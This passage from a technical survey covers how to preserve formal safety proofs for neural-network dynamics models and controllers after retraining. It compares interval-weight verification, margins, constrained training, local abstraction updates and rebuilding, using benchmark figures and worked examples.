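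A gradient update after each of 100 time steps changed the weights to reduce the prediction error. The largest change in one step was around 0.0005. At every step, the verifier had to show that the predicted velocities and accelerations stayed within fixed limits for all inputs in a given region, which it had divided into 250 branches.

Wei and Liu first kept the old branches instead of splitting the input region again. They had chosen the branches from the region's shape, so updating the network did not make them less suitable. They then built an interval network by replacing the weights with ranges five times as wide as the largest one-step change, or about 0.0025 either way. As long as the updated weights stayed within these ranges, the verifier reused the interval network's reachable sets. In a second test they updated only the last layer, so the verifier could also start from stored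 values at the last unchanged layer.

| Layers updated | Method | Time per step | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | From scratch | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
| All | Old branches | 3.90 s | 93.67% |
| All | Old branches, interval weights | 0.43 s | 93.14% |
| Last only | From scratch | 11.40 s | 94.38% |
| Last only | Old branches | 3.94 s | 93.69% |
| Last only | Old branches, interval weights | 0.38 s | 93.67% |
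| Last only | Old branches, stored values | 0.47 s | 93.69% |
| Last only | All three | 0.12 s | 93.67% |

Coverage is the share of randomly sampled inputs that fall in a branch the verifier has settled. Interval weights made verification nine times as fast as keeping only the branches did, and lowered coverage by about half a percentage point. When only the last layer changed, the three methods together were about 94 times as fast as starting from scratch.

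According to Wei and Liu, bounding an interval network takes no longer than bounding an ordinary one. A fall in average time per update from 3.90 to 0.43 seconds would therefore be consistent with one full pass about every nine updates. A range of five times the largest step is guaranteed to cover only five updates, but it can last longer because successive updates rarely move a weight in the same direction by the full step.

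The method also worked on an image classifier, where reusing the old branches cut the time per step from 74.8 seconds to 24.3, and adding interval weights cut it further to 7.8.

Results for an abstraction are likely to be weaker, for two reasons. First, every method left about 6% of the input region unsettled, so none of these runs proved the property completely. Second, the limits on the output were loose. Input velocities were below 1 in magnitude, while predicted velocities only had to stay below 5. The limit of 10 on the difference between successive predictions had no effect, because two velocities below 5 in magnitude can't differ by that much. If a grid divided velocities from −1 to 1 into 100 cells, each cell would be 0.02 wide, and a range of weights that barely reduces coverage here could invalidate most of the grid's transitions.

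### Choosing the width and leaving the range

A wider range of weights stays valid through more updates, but fewer transitions can be proved for it. Wei and Liu measured this tradeoff on the motion network with ranges from 0 to 20 times the largest one-step change. They used 400, 500 and 600 branches, which gave coverage of 70%, 90% and 100% with ordinary weights. In all three cases, a range of about five times the largest one-step change lost almost no coverage and saved most of the computation time. They also point out that smaller branches tolerate wider ranges because each has fewer undecided ReLU units. This favors fine grids, although their margins are also thinner.

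How wide the range of weights should be depends on how fast the model learns. When Wei and Liu made the weights change up to five times as fast, the method lost much of its advantage. Changing the width of the network made little difference.

The proof no longer covers the network once any weight leaves its range, so Wei and Liu build a new interval network around the current weights in the background while the old range is still valid. Suppose a range lasts for five updates and proving a new one takes T updates. By the time the new proof is ready, the weights have already had T updates to move from the center of the new range. If a single process starts the next proof immediately, it needs another T updates to finish, so 2T must be no more than five. If several processes take turns, each proof can take longer.

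If the new proof isn't ready in time, the engineer can keep using the last proved weights until it is. If only a few weights are out of range, the engineer can also reuse part of the old proof. Moving those weights back to their limits gives a network that the proof covers. The engineer then bounds how far the actual network's output can differ from that network's and enlarges the interval network's reachable sets by this amount.

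In the four-cell example with r = 0.01, suppose an update raises the 0.8 weight to 0.83, which is 0.02 above its limit of 0.81. The first unit's value in B is at most 2.03, so the output rises by at most 0.041. This raises the bound for B from 1.954 to 1.995, so the transition still holds. The verifier doesn't need to be rerun for cells whose bounds leave enough room for the increase.

### Leaving room in the predictions instead of the weights

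An interval network fixes the range of allowed weights in advance. The engineer can also fix in advance how far the predictions may move, whatever causes the change. Control engineers have long built such margins into abstractions, as Liu and Ozay (2016) did in "Finite abstractions with robustness margins for temporal logic-based control synthesis". According to later work, their margins cover the system's behavior between samples, imperfect state measurements and unmodeled dynamics.

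For retraining, the engineer enlarges every reachable set by a fixed allowance before recording the transitions. The abstraction then remains sound for any update whose output change bound is no larger than the allowance. In the four-cell network, the update that raised 0.8 to 0.88 changed the output by at most 0.24 in cells A, B and C, so an allowance of 0.24 would have covered it from the start. With that allowance, B's stored set becomes 0.86 to 2.14 and gains transitions to A and C, but there is still no path to D. As with a wide weight range, the enlargement adds transitions that may make the proof fail.

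*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) shows that the guarantee of a controller built on an ordinary abstraction often survives larger changes in the next state than the abstraction itself does. For each cell and control input, the paper calculates how far the next state could move without invalidating the finished controller's guarantee, so the margin depends on the property being guaranteed. A 2025 paper by the same group instead calculated how far the next state could move without invalidating the abstraction, which is essentially the margin used earlier.

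For a safety property, the next state only has to land in a cell from which the controller can keep the system safe, even if that cell isn't a recorded successor. In the four-cell network, which has no control input, these cells are A, B and C, so the next state has to stay between 0 and 3.

| Cell | Stored reachable set | Margin for the transitions | Margin for safety | Largest change at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
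| A | 0.3 to 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| B | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| C | 1.9 to 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Cell B failed the earlier margin test, and its transitions needed repair. With the safety margin, all three cells pass and the verdict remains valid without any change to the graph.

When the goal is to reach a target, the synthesis algorithm first finds the cells that can reach it in one step, then those that can reach it in two, and so on. Ait Si and colleagues measure the distance to the edge of the smallest of these sets that contains all of the cell's successors. If the next state only had to land in any of these cells, the system might circle forever without reaching the target. Their method also covers goals such as visiting a region repeatedly.

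One of Ait Si and colleagues' examples is a simulated robot with two position variables and a heading, which has to keep returning to a region while avoiding obstacles. The arena is about 10 units across. The margins ranged from 0 to 0.7 and averaged 0.079 in each direction, or less than 1% of the arena's width. The robot completed its task under disturbances at the calculated margins, but a larger disturbance drove it into an obstacle. When the controller had several valid inputs, they picked the one with the largest margin. An engineer who expects to retrain the model could do the same. Building the abstraction took about two minutes, and computing the controller took just over three more.

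The robot has known equations of motion, and the guarantee covers disturbances to its next state, not changes to weights. To use it for a retrained network, the engineer has to bound the output change in each cell after every update, which takes more work than comparing weights with their limits. But the margin applies to any new network, including one with a different architecture, and an update that shifts many weights without changing the predictions much will stay within it.

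### Training inside a proved range

If the engineer knows the proved range before training, they can constrain training to keep the weights inside it. Most of the work on this comes from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Its guarantees usually concern accuracy on old data, which is weaker than what is needed here, because a transition has to hold at every state in a cell.

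Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, introduced a method called InterContiNet that gives every weight a center and a radius. After each task, it shrinks the radii until interval arithmetic shows that a chosen share of the training examples will be classified correctly by every network in the resulting box. The next task has to be learned inside that box. To guarantee this, the program doesn't train the weight w directly. It trains an unrestricted number μ and sets

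w = w* + ε* · tanh(μ)

where w* and ε* are the old center and radius. Since tanh is always between −1 and 1, no training step can push w out. When the new task is finished, the program chooses a new box inside the old one.

The guarantee is a minimum accuracy on the old task's training data. In one experiment, the network classified 95.3% of the first task's examples correctly. With the threshold set at 95% of that figure, its accuracy on those examples could never fall below about 90.5%, whatever it learned afterward. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the training set.

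Wołczyk and colleagues divided image datasets into five tasks and measured average accuracy after the last one. In the first scenario, the network has separate outputs for each task and is told which task an image belongs to. In the second, the tasks share two labels but contain different images. In the third, the network has to tell all ten classes apart.

| Images | Scenario | Ordinary training, one task after another | Training inside the box | All tasks at once |
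|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Separate outputs | 96.3% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Digits | Shared labels | 64.6% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| Digits | All ten classes | 19.0% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| Photographs | Separate outputs | 64.7% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| Photographs | Shared labels | 69.2% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| Photographs | All ten classes | 15.6% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

The shared-label scenario is most like updating a dynamics model, whose outputs keep their meaning while the data come from new conditions. In that scenario, the confined network finished about 21 percentage points below one trained on all the tasks at once. That gap includes both forgetting and failure to learn, and ordinary sequential training did no better. With a stricter threshold, the box shrank faster and the network learned less of each new task. But it could still learn at the end of a sequence of 20 tasks.

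Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest box that works. Their program alternates between widening the ranges and increasing a penalty if the interval bounds violate the accuracy requirement. Afterward, it checks the box against the true requirement. Training can then use any algorithm, as long as the program moves each weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

Their guarantee covers average accuracy on the old task, including unseen examples from the same distribution, and has a stated probability of being wrong. The required correction for the limited number of test examples lowers the certified accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, given 10,000 examples and a 1% chance that the guarantee is wrong.

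The best accuracy on the next task came from boxes the program had found early on, not from the largest box. The program kept widening the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output while leaving the important weights almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes and let the training program choose among them.

Results were much better when a little data from the next task was available. In a test with handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% with a standard box. Using the new data to decide which weights needed room to change, and fixing 82.5% of the weights, raised accuracy to an average of 73%, although individual runs varied widely. Fixing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy to about 7%. An engineer who knows what kind of data the next update will contain could decide in the same way which of the dynamics model's weights need room to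 change.

Finding a box for the small digit network took about 13 seconds. The whole procedure took 43 seconds for two tasks, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

To protect an abstraction, the engineer would have to replace the average accuracy requirement with a separate requirement for every cell, because a box of weights could satisfy the average while the successors of a few cells moved into unsafe regions. The same optimization could penalize how far each cell's bounds extend beyond its successor set. None of these papers tried this, but interval bounds take at most four times as long as an ordinary forward pass, so including every cell of a 10,000-cell grid should be practical for a small network.

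*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) presents a method for protecting properties that, like transitions, hold over whole input regions. "Regression" here means losing earlier behavior, and Pham and Sun tested the method on classifiers and collision-avoidance controllers. The method stores a range of values for every neuron, much like the inner-layer sets of Cheng and Yan, and tries to keep the retrained network's values within those ranges rather than limiting the weights themselves.

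It does this in three stages. It first adds to the training data a few examples from each protected region, labeled by the old network. During training, it penalizes neuron values that leave their stored ranges. Finally, it checks whether the stored ranges still hold, reruns the verifier if they don't, and adjusts biases if the property still can't be proved.

Suppose a neuron has a stored range of l to u, and its weighted inputs add up to between p and P before the bias. Any bias from l − p to u − P brings its values back within the stored range. For example, the first unit in the four-cell network might have a stored range of 0.95 to 2.1 in cell B. If an update raises its input weight to 1.08, its values run from 1.08 to 2.16, and any bias between −0.13 and −0.06 brings them back. But the neuron has only one bias, which must work for every cell in the grid. When no such value exists, Pham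 and Sun's program first tries to relax the stored ranges, and it abandons the certificate if that doesn't help.

The full method preserved every property tested. Of 42 ACAS Xu controllers that satisfied a safety property, all still did after retraining with the full method, compared with 37 after ordinary retraining, and accuracy was about the same. Only one controller needed its biases adjusted, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. On the digit and photograph classifiers, ordinary retraining broke all 25 robustness properties of each network.

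The network forgot more over several rounds of retraining. After four retrainings with new digits, it was still proven to behave correctly near 25 images, but it classified only 34.2% of all digits correctly. With a fifth of the old training data available, accuracy was 89.5%, close to the 90.1% of ordinary retraining with the same data. For photographs, the corresponding figures were 33.8% and 45.8%.

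Since the final check runs on the retrained network itself, the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the earlier stages worked. But the engineer learns only after retraining whether the proof still holds.

### Two 2026 methods for updating a deployed network

Two recent papers promise safe updates to networks already in use, but neither certifies a range of weights in the sense an abstraction needs.

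*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concerns language models stored with 4-bit weights. Rounding to 4 bits gives every value in an interval the same code, so a weight can move within its interval without changing the stored file. Liu, Lu and colleagues train only inside these intervals, using the same tanh technique as InterContiNet. They guarantee that rounding the updated weights gives exactly the released codes, and they check this on every constrained weight. They state that tests of the released model don't carry over to the updated model, because the updated model computes a different function.

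An engineer could close this gap for a dynamics model by proving the transitions for an interval network whose ranges are the rounding intervals. But interval arithmetic would probably prove very little, because these intervals are wide. If a layer's weights run from −0.4 to 0.4, sixteen evenly spaced codes are 0.053 apart, so each weight can move by almost 0.027 either way, more than ten times the range Wei and Liu used.

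Even with so much room, learning became harder over time. Liu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model six tasks in a row, rounding the weights again after every second task to make more room. In one run, recall of newly taught material fell from 0.76 on the first task to 0.38 on the last.

They also found a problem with moving weights back into range only at the end of training. After one training run had gone badly wrong, they moved every weight back inside its interval, but the model was still useless, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of about 2 million. A working model scores in the tens. If an engineer did this with a proved range, the resulting dynamics model would still satisfy the old transitions but could predict the system very badly. Enforcing the limits at every training step ensures that the deployed network is the one that was trained.

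*Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) keeps the old weights and changes the network's internal values during each use. The method applies to graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The system releases a modified prediction only if a checker confirms that no class's probability has fallen below a fixed fraction of the old network's. Otherwise, it returns the old prediction. This guarantee holds for each output regardless of the quality of the proposed change. In a test on a graph of research papers, the average improvement was small, and each use took 1.42 times as long as one pass through the old network.

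An engineer could adapt this idea to an abstraction by running the old and new dynamics models side by side and limiting the new prediction to within the cell's margin of the old one. For example, the update to 0.88 sends x = 2 in cell B to 2.06. The old prediction was 1.9 and the margin is 0.1, so the combined model would return 2.0, which is still in B. Every stored transition then holds for the combined model, however the engineer trained the new network. The combined model takes twice the computation, and its predictions can't differ from the old ones by more than the margin, even when the true next state lies farther away.

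### Can a range be wide enough to learn in and still prove anything?

Learning needs wide weight ranges, which make proofs harder, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge. Uncertainty in the early layers loosens the bounds most because every later layer magnifies it, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. For the pretrained image and language models in their experiments, they trained and certified only the final part of the network.

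Unfortunately, the early layers may need wider ranges, since the front layers of Wei and Liu's motion network changed most from step to step. Their range of 0.0025 covers only five updates of the largest size if a weight keeps moving in one direction, while a fine-tuning run may take thousands of steps. The number of steps alone doesn't determine how far the weights move, but a range that was useful for a few online updates may be far too narrow for a full retraining.

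A grid makes the conflict worse because all cells share the same weights. If the engineer wants to keep every stored transition, the cell with the smallest margin limits the range of weights for the whole network, and among 10,000 cells, some will probably have almost no margin.

The engineer can avoid this by limiting the interval proof to the cells that have enough room and having the verifier recheck the others after each update. Wei and Liu's coverage figures suggest this could work, since using interval weights reduced coverage by only about half a percent of the region. The engineer can also give the thin cells extra transitions in advance, as with B in the four-cell example, provided that this creates no path to an unsafe cell.

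Limiting which weights may change also helps. In cell B, each of the seven parameters can move by just over 0.018 before the stored transition fails. If only the output layer's weights and bias change, each can move by 0.033. A low-rank adapter could extend this to earlier layers. If the engineer fixes the first of a rank-2 adapter's two thin matrices and gives ranges only to the second, each unit has two uncertain weights instead of 100, although the values they multiply may be larger. Nobody has tested this on an abstraction.

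The published results don't show how wide a range of weights could be proved for a dynamics model, because nearly all of them use interval arithmetic, which gives the loosest bounds. In the example, splitting cell C once raised the provable r from 0.04 to 0.05. Verifiers that track how the units depend on the same state should give tighter bounds. Small dynamics models are also the most favorable case, because they have few layers to magnify the uncertainty and the cells to bound are small.

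Dynamics models have a further problem that classifiers and controllers don't. Engineers usually retrain a dynamics model because the physical system no longer behaves as predicted. If the system has changed by more than the range allows, a model whose weights must stay within that range can't learn the new behavior. The proofs still hold for the model, but its transitions no longer match those of the physical system.

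## Recomputing only the cells where the dynamics changed

A change in the physical system may push the new weights outside a proved range but affect only one part of the state space. For example, a robot may slip on one wet patch of floor and move normally everywhere else. The engineer can then recompute the transitions for that part and keep the rest. Control engineers already update abstractions this way, mostly for systems with known equations or for statistical models that improve with data.

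### Finding the affected cells

*Incremental Abstraction Computation for Symbolic Controller Synthesis in a Changing Environment* (Bai, Mallik and colleagues, 2019) starts from known equations of motion plus a disturbance, an unpredictable push of limited size. In one example, a vehicle crosses a building and learns on the way that the disturbance in one room is stronger than assumed. A stronger push can carry the vehicle into more cells, so the old transitions from that room may be incomplete.

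Transitions from cells outside the changed region may also be wrong, because the abstraction records the vehicle's state only at fixed intervals and the vehicle can enter and leave the region between recordings. The program therefore queues the cells in the region and their neighbors and recomputes them one by one. If any path from a cell passes through the region, the program adds that cell's neighbors to the queue. Bai and colleagues prove that the finished abstraction is identical to one rebuilt from scratch.

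A neural dynamics model maps each state directly to the next one, so a cell's transitions depend only on the model's outputs for states in that cell, and this outward search is unnecessary.

| System | Cells | Share of state space changed | Share recomputed | Full rebuild | Local update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 5 state variables | 195,657 | 9% | 14.4% | 34 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 1,259,712 | 12.5% | 18.75% | 815 s | 235 s |

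These runs used a machine with 192 processor cores. For the quadrotor, recomputing less than a fifth of the abstraction took more than a quarter of the full time, probably because the cores had to share one queue. A simpler version without a queue recomputes everything within one time step's travel of the changed region. It took 155 seconds for the quadrotor, but for the vehicle it covered the whole state space and saved nothing. The queue-based version also loses its advantage as the changed region approaches the size of the whole state space.

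Bai and colleagues leave open the safety problem that the vehicle could already be in a cell from which no controller can guarantee success when it discovers the stronger disturbance. Retraining a model during operation carries the same risk.

### Waiting until new data make a difference

*Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues, 2020) updates an abstraction as a Gaussian process learns from new data. The next state is the sum of a known function, an unknown function and bounded noise. For each state, the Gaussian process gives an interval that contains the unknown function's true value if the function is as smooth as assumed. The program intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the intervals never grow, and more data can remove transitions but never add any.

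Recomputing every cell after each batch of data would be slow, because the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore update cells lazily. Their program records which data it last used for each cell. It recomputes the cell's transitions only if the variance, which measures the Gaussian process's uncertainty, has since fallen by more than a chosen threshold. Otherwise it keeps the old transitions, which are still sound because the older, wider interval also contains the true value.

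They tested the scheme on a simulated cruise control system whose state consists of the speeds of two cars and the gap between them. The effect of air drag was unknown. In each round, the following car collected 80 data points without leaving the region already proved safe, and the program then updated the abstraction. The program stopped after six rounds, when the safe region no longer grew. The final abstraction had 35,017 states, 11 control inputs and 296,727 transitions. Lazy updating, together with a shortcut in computing the safe region, took much less time than full recomputation but proved a smaller region safe, because some cells kept transitions that the newer data would have ruled out.

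This lazy rule isn't safe for a retrained network. In the cruise control example, skipping a cell makes the Gaussian process abstraction less precise, but the old transitions remain sound because the cars' true behavior never changes and only the estimate of it improves. Retraining replaces the function f itself, so a skipped cell may lack a transition that the new network makes, which would make the abstraction unsound.

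### When the old winning region still holds

After updating the transitions, the engineer has to search the graph again. If the model has control inputs, the search looks for the winning region, the set of cells from which some controller can guarantee the required property. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) describes the usual way to compute it, which applies one operation repeatedly. Write S(q, u) for the successor set of cell q under input u. For any set of cells W,

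Pre(W) = all cells q that have an input u with S(q, u) ⊆ W and S(q, u) not empty

These are the cells from which the controller can force the next state into W.

For a safety property, the program starts with all safe cells and repeatedly removes those that are not in Pre(W), where W is the current set, until nothing changes. To reuse earlier work, it can start from the old winning region instead. The result is sound however the update changed the transitions, because every cell left when the loop stops is safe and has an input that keeps the next state among the remaining cells. This is enough to guarantee safety wherever the loop started.

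However, the loop can't add cells that were outside the old region, so it may miss some that have become winnable. Whether it does depends on the update:

- If the update only added successors to inputs that already had some, the loop finds the exact new region. Extra successors only make the controller's task harder, so every cell that is winnable now was also winnable before.
- If the update only removed successors, and left every input with at least one, the old region and the old controller remain valid without any calculation. The region may no longer be the largest possible, and to find the largest one the program has to start from all safe cells.

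The condition about empty successor sets is needed because an input with no successors can't keep the system safe. A network always produces some next state, so an empty set usually means the next state is off the grid. Adams and colleagues avoid this problem by treating everything outside the grid as one extra cell.

In the second case, Hashimoto and colleagues shorten the search for the largest region. Removing transitions only makes control easier, so a cell that remained after a given round of the old search will also remain after that round of the new one. The program therefore checks only the cells that the old search had eliminated by that round.

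Retraining usually adds some transitions and removes others, so the loop gives a region that is valid but perhaps too small. The engineer can instead keep all the old transitions and only add new ones. The loop then finds the exact region for that graph, but the graph's spurious transitions may make the region smaller than necessary.

In the four-cell network from earlier sections, f(x) = 0.8 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2) + 0.3, an update can leave the safe region unchanged but still require a new controller. Cell D is unsafe. Suppose the model also has a brake that lowers the next state by 0.5, which the old controller never uses, and an update raises the weight 0.8 to 1.2. Without braking, states in C now move to between 2.7 and 3.4, so some reach D. With braking, they move to between 2.2 and 2.9 and stay in C. Cells A and B still don't need the brake, because A leads only to A and B, and B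 leads only to B and C. One pass over the old region of A, B and C confirms that it is still safe if the controller brakes in C, and the controller doesn't have to change anywhere else.

### Why reaching a goal is different

When the system has to reach a goal, the program instead starts from the goal cells and adds Pre(W) at each step. If an update only removed transitions and left every input with at least one successor, the program can continue from the old region and will find the new one exactly.

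If the update added transitions, continuing from the old region can give a false guarantee. Suppose cell P leads only to the goal and cell Q leads only to P, so both can reach the goal. An update then adds a transition from P to Q. All the successors of P and Q are still in the old region, so nothing appears to be wrong, but the system could alternate between P and Q forever. The program's loop only adds cells, so it can't remove these two, and the program has to start again.

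The program doesn't always have to restart from the goal. If it saved the step at which it added each cell, it can keep every cell added before the first cell with a new transition. New transitions are also harmless if they lead only to cells added earlier than the cell they start from, because the system still gets closer to the goal with each transition. The margins that Ait Si and colleagues calculate for reaching a target rely on the same ordering.

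Recomputing the controller from scratch may add little time in practice. Bai and colleagues did this after every update, and it took 17 seconds for the quadrotor and 2 seconds for the vehicle, compared with 815 and 34 seconds to build the full abstractions. If bounding a neural network over each cell takes longer, the graph search that computes the controller will be an even smaller part of the total. Reusing the winning region is more useful when the property is hard to analyze.

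### Continuing an old solution as data arrive

Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, study a harder property of this kind. A robot has to keep returning to a goal region while avoiding obstacles, and the controller must guarantee this with probability one. The equations of motion are unknown, but the noise has known limits l and h, and a known constant L limits how fast the next state can vary with the current one. For one state variable, a recorded move from xᵢ to yᵢ then gives

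yᵢ − L|x − xᵢ| − h ≤ f(x) ≤ yᵢ + L|x − xᵢ| − l

for every state x under the same input. Each new sample adds another pair of limits, and the program keeps the tightest ones.

The program uses these limits to compute two sets for each cell and input. The first contains every cell the robot might reach, and the second contains the cells it is certain to reach eventually if it keeps using that input from that cell. As data arrive, the first set can only shrink and the second can only grow. The abstraction is a game in which the controller picks an input and an opponent, representing noise and missing knowledge, picks what happens next. Sağlam and colleagues prove that new data can only enlarge the controller's winning region.

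Their solver gives each position in the game a rank and raises the ranks until they satisfy a set of consistency rules. The controller can win from exactly those positions whose rank reaches the maximum. New data can only raise the final ranks, so the solver can continue from the old ones (a warm start). This would be unsafe if an update could lower the correct ranks, because some old ranks might already be too high. The solver never lowers a rank, so it could mark a position as winnable when it isn't.

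In the main experiment, the robot gathered data in a five-room apartment, one room at a time. For the first room, the warm start took 18.69 seconds, compared with 173.37 seconds for solving the whole game again. Over all five rooms, the warm start was 5 to 14 times as fast. A second experiment improved the data for many randomly chosen regions at once.

| Grid | Regions with new data | Warm start | Solving again |
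|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 15 | 0.10 s | 40 s |
| 25 × 25 | 20 | 29 s | 40 s |
| 35 × 35 | 40 | 0.22 s | 121 s |
| 35 × 35 | 50 | 373 s | 122 s |
| 45 × 45 | 60 | 0.36 s | 256 s |

The advantage can disappear suddenly. On the 35 × 35 grid, going from 40 to 50 regions turned a speedup of about 550x into a threefold slowdown. This may be because ranks rise in small steps, so the solver has to raise a position's rank many times before it reaches the maximum. That takes a lot of work if an update makes a large part of the grid winnable at once. These times cover only solving the game, not recomputing the transitions.

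A retrained network doesn't meet the condition for this warm start, because it can add possible next states as well as remove them. Sağlam and colleagues mention a related algorithm from 2024 with heuristics for updates that do both. Without those heuristics, the engineer can reuse the unaffected transitions and solve the game again from the beginning.

### Keeping a probabilistic guarantee

All of these methods recompute the transitions in the changed region, so the engineer needs to know the new dynamics there. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, ask what guarantee remains if the engineer knows where the dynamics changed but not how. Their method works on a probabilistic certificate instead of a finite abstraction. This is a function C, usually a neural network, that assigns a nonnegative number to each state. It proves that the system reaches its target without entering an unsafe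 state, with probability at least ρ, if it meets three conditions:

- C is at most 1 at every starting state.
- C is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, the expected value of C falls by at least some fixed amount at each step, except where C is already at least 1/(1 − ρ).

Because C tends to fall, the probability that it ever rises from 1 to k is at most 1/k. With ρ = 0.88, C is at least 1/0.12 (about 8.33) in every unsafe state, so the system enters one with probability at most 0.12.

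Now suppose the dynamics change somewhere in a region, and let inf C be the lowest value of C there (strictly, its greatest lower bound). To enter the region, the system has to climb to at least inf C, which happens with probability at most 1/inf C. VeRecycle assumes that every run that enters the region fails, so the new guarantee is

ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/inf C)

In Lutz and colleagues' example, a robot must move from room 4 of a warehouse to room 5 without hitting a wall, and the original certificate guarantees success with probability 0.88. Room 2, which the robot doesn't need to go through but might drift into, then becomes unusable. VeRecycle lowers the guarantee to 0.70, which means the lowest value of C in room 2 is about 3.33, since 1 − 1/3.33 = 0.70.

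Lutz and colleagues prove that this certificate can't support a higher guarantee without more information about the new dynamics, because the robot might never leave the changed region. If inf C is below 1, the certificate gives no guarantee. This can easily happen when the changed region contains a starting state, because C is at most 1 at that state.

The calculation needs only a lower bound on C over the changed region, which interval arithmetic can provide. Dividing the region into smaller pieces tightens the bound.

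The experiments covered nine navigation tasks in a simulated nine-room building, each combined with seven possible changed rooms. Making a certificate from scratch took an average of 919 seconds on Nvidia A100 GPUs. Adapting the old one took about a tenth as long, and VeRecycle reduced the computation by three orders of magnitude compared with starting from scratch.

The quality of the guarantee depended on the original certificate. For certificates with low values only in the starting and target rooms, the average guarantee was 0.65 with VeRecycle, 0.64 after adapting the old certificate and 0.53 after starting from scratch. When a certificate also had low values in rooms that the robot didn't need, adapting it raised those values and often gave a better guarantee than VeRecycle.

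Lutz and colleagues also combined several short tasks into a route from room 0 to room 8. The guarantee for a route is the product of the guarantees for its parts. When the dynamics in room 2 changed, the original route through that room lost its guarantee. A route through rooms 3, 4 and 7 still had a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34. Over all seven changed rooms, the average guarantee was 0.38 with VeRecycle, 0.42 after adapting the old certificates and 0.20 after starting from scratch. VeRecycle did worst when the changed room was next to the target, averaging 0.24 compared with 0.40 for adapted certificates.

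An engineer can apply the same idea to a finite abstraction by marking every changed cell as unsafe and searching the graph again. This requires no analysis of the new network, but it fails if the system can't avoid those cells. In the four-cell network without a brake, for example, the system starts in A and can move to B, so marking B as unsafe would make the proof fail.

### When an update changes the output everywhere

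The main objection to local updating is that neural networks don't change locally. A network uses the same weights for many states, so a single gradient step can change its output everywhere. Changing the output layer's bias, for instance, shifts every prediction by the same amount. If an engineer retrains a network on data from a wet patch of floor, its predictions for dry floor will probably change too. In a Gaussian process with a typical setup, by contrast, a new data point mostly affects predictions for similar states.

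In that case, the changed region, as Bai and colleagues define it, is the whole state space, so a local update has to rebuild the whole abstraction. VeRecycle can't provide a useful guarantee either, because the changed region contains the starting states.

But a small change in a prediction often leaves the transitions intact. The engineer can bound the output change in each cell, as in the margin test, and recompute only the cells where the bound exceeds the margin. In the four-cell network, for example, no cells needed recomputing after the update to 0.84, and only B and D did after the update to 0.88.

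This answer makes local updating possible, but it may not save much time. Bai and colleagues knew the changed region in advance, while the engineer has to find it by bounding the change in every cell. As with the margin test, this saves time mainly in cells that needed many splits. The affected region may also be much larger than theirs. The changed regions in their two main tests covered 9% and 12.5% of the state space. By the rough estimate given earlier, a change of a tenth of a cell's width would affect about 34% of cells in a system with two state variables and 65% in one with five. If all cells took equally long, recomputing 65% of them would make the update at most about 1.5 times as fast as a rebuild.

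Cell-by-cell bounds could also extend VeRecycle to retrained networks. Suppose C changes by at most K per unit of distance, and its expected value falls by at least δ per step from every state in cell q. If the network's output changes by at most D(q), the expected next value of C rises by at most K × D(q), so C still falls on average whenever

K × D(q) < δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the cell tolerates any output change below 0.025. Cells that fail this test would form the changed region, and the formula for ρ′ would apply to them. Lutz and colleagues didn't try this, and it would help only if the failing cells were far from the starting states in terms of C.

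Another option is to prepare the controller for changes before they happen. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) adds transitions to the abstraction for rare, large disturbances, such as an office robot driving through spilled water. Among the controllers that meet the requirements when no such disturbance occurs, the method picks one that tolerates as many disturbances as possible. An engineer could add transitions for likely model updates in the same way. But spilled water disturbs the robot only occasionally, while a transition added by retraining can occur every time the system visits the affected cell. The guarantee would therefore carry over only for cells from which the controller can tolerate an unlimited number of disturbances.

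The engineer can also choose a model in which updates are local. Yang, Mo and Xiang's hybrid model, for example, has a separate small network for each part of the state space. If the engineer retrains only the network that covers the wet patch and leaves the boundaries between the parts unchanged, the predictions everywhere else stay the same. Only the cells that overlap the retrained network's part need new transitions.

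## The case for rebuilding the abstraction from scratch

The engineer can discard the old abstraction and build a new one for the new network, instead of localizing the update or repairing its effects. This works after any kind of update, including training from new initial weights or a change in the number of layers. It doesn't require a bound on how much the network's output changed or any match between old and new units. Verifiers have become much faster since researchers measured many of the speedups from reuse, which weakens the objection that rebuilding takes too long.

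### What an engineer gains by starting over

A cell's transitions depend only on the network and that cell, so the engineer can divide the cells among any number of machines, and twice as many machines finish in about half the time. The machines don't need a shared queue like the one that probably slowed Bai and colleagues' local updates.

A rebuild also lets the engineer redraw the cells. In the four-cell network, f(x) = 0.8 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2) + 0.3, the border between B and C is at 2. Raising the weight 0.8 to 0.88 sends some states in B as far as 2.06, so the repaired graph has a transition from B to C. If the engineer moves the border to 2.1, B covers the states from 1 to 2.1, and the new network maps them to values between 1.18 and 2.098. B's only transition is then to itself again, so the graph shows that a run starting in A never leaves A and B. The border at 2 suited the old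 network, but the new network's graph can't show this containment with that border because it has a transition from B to C.

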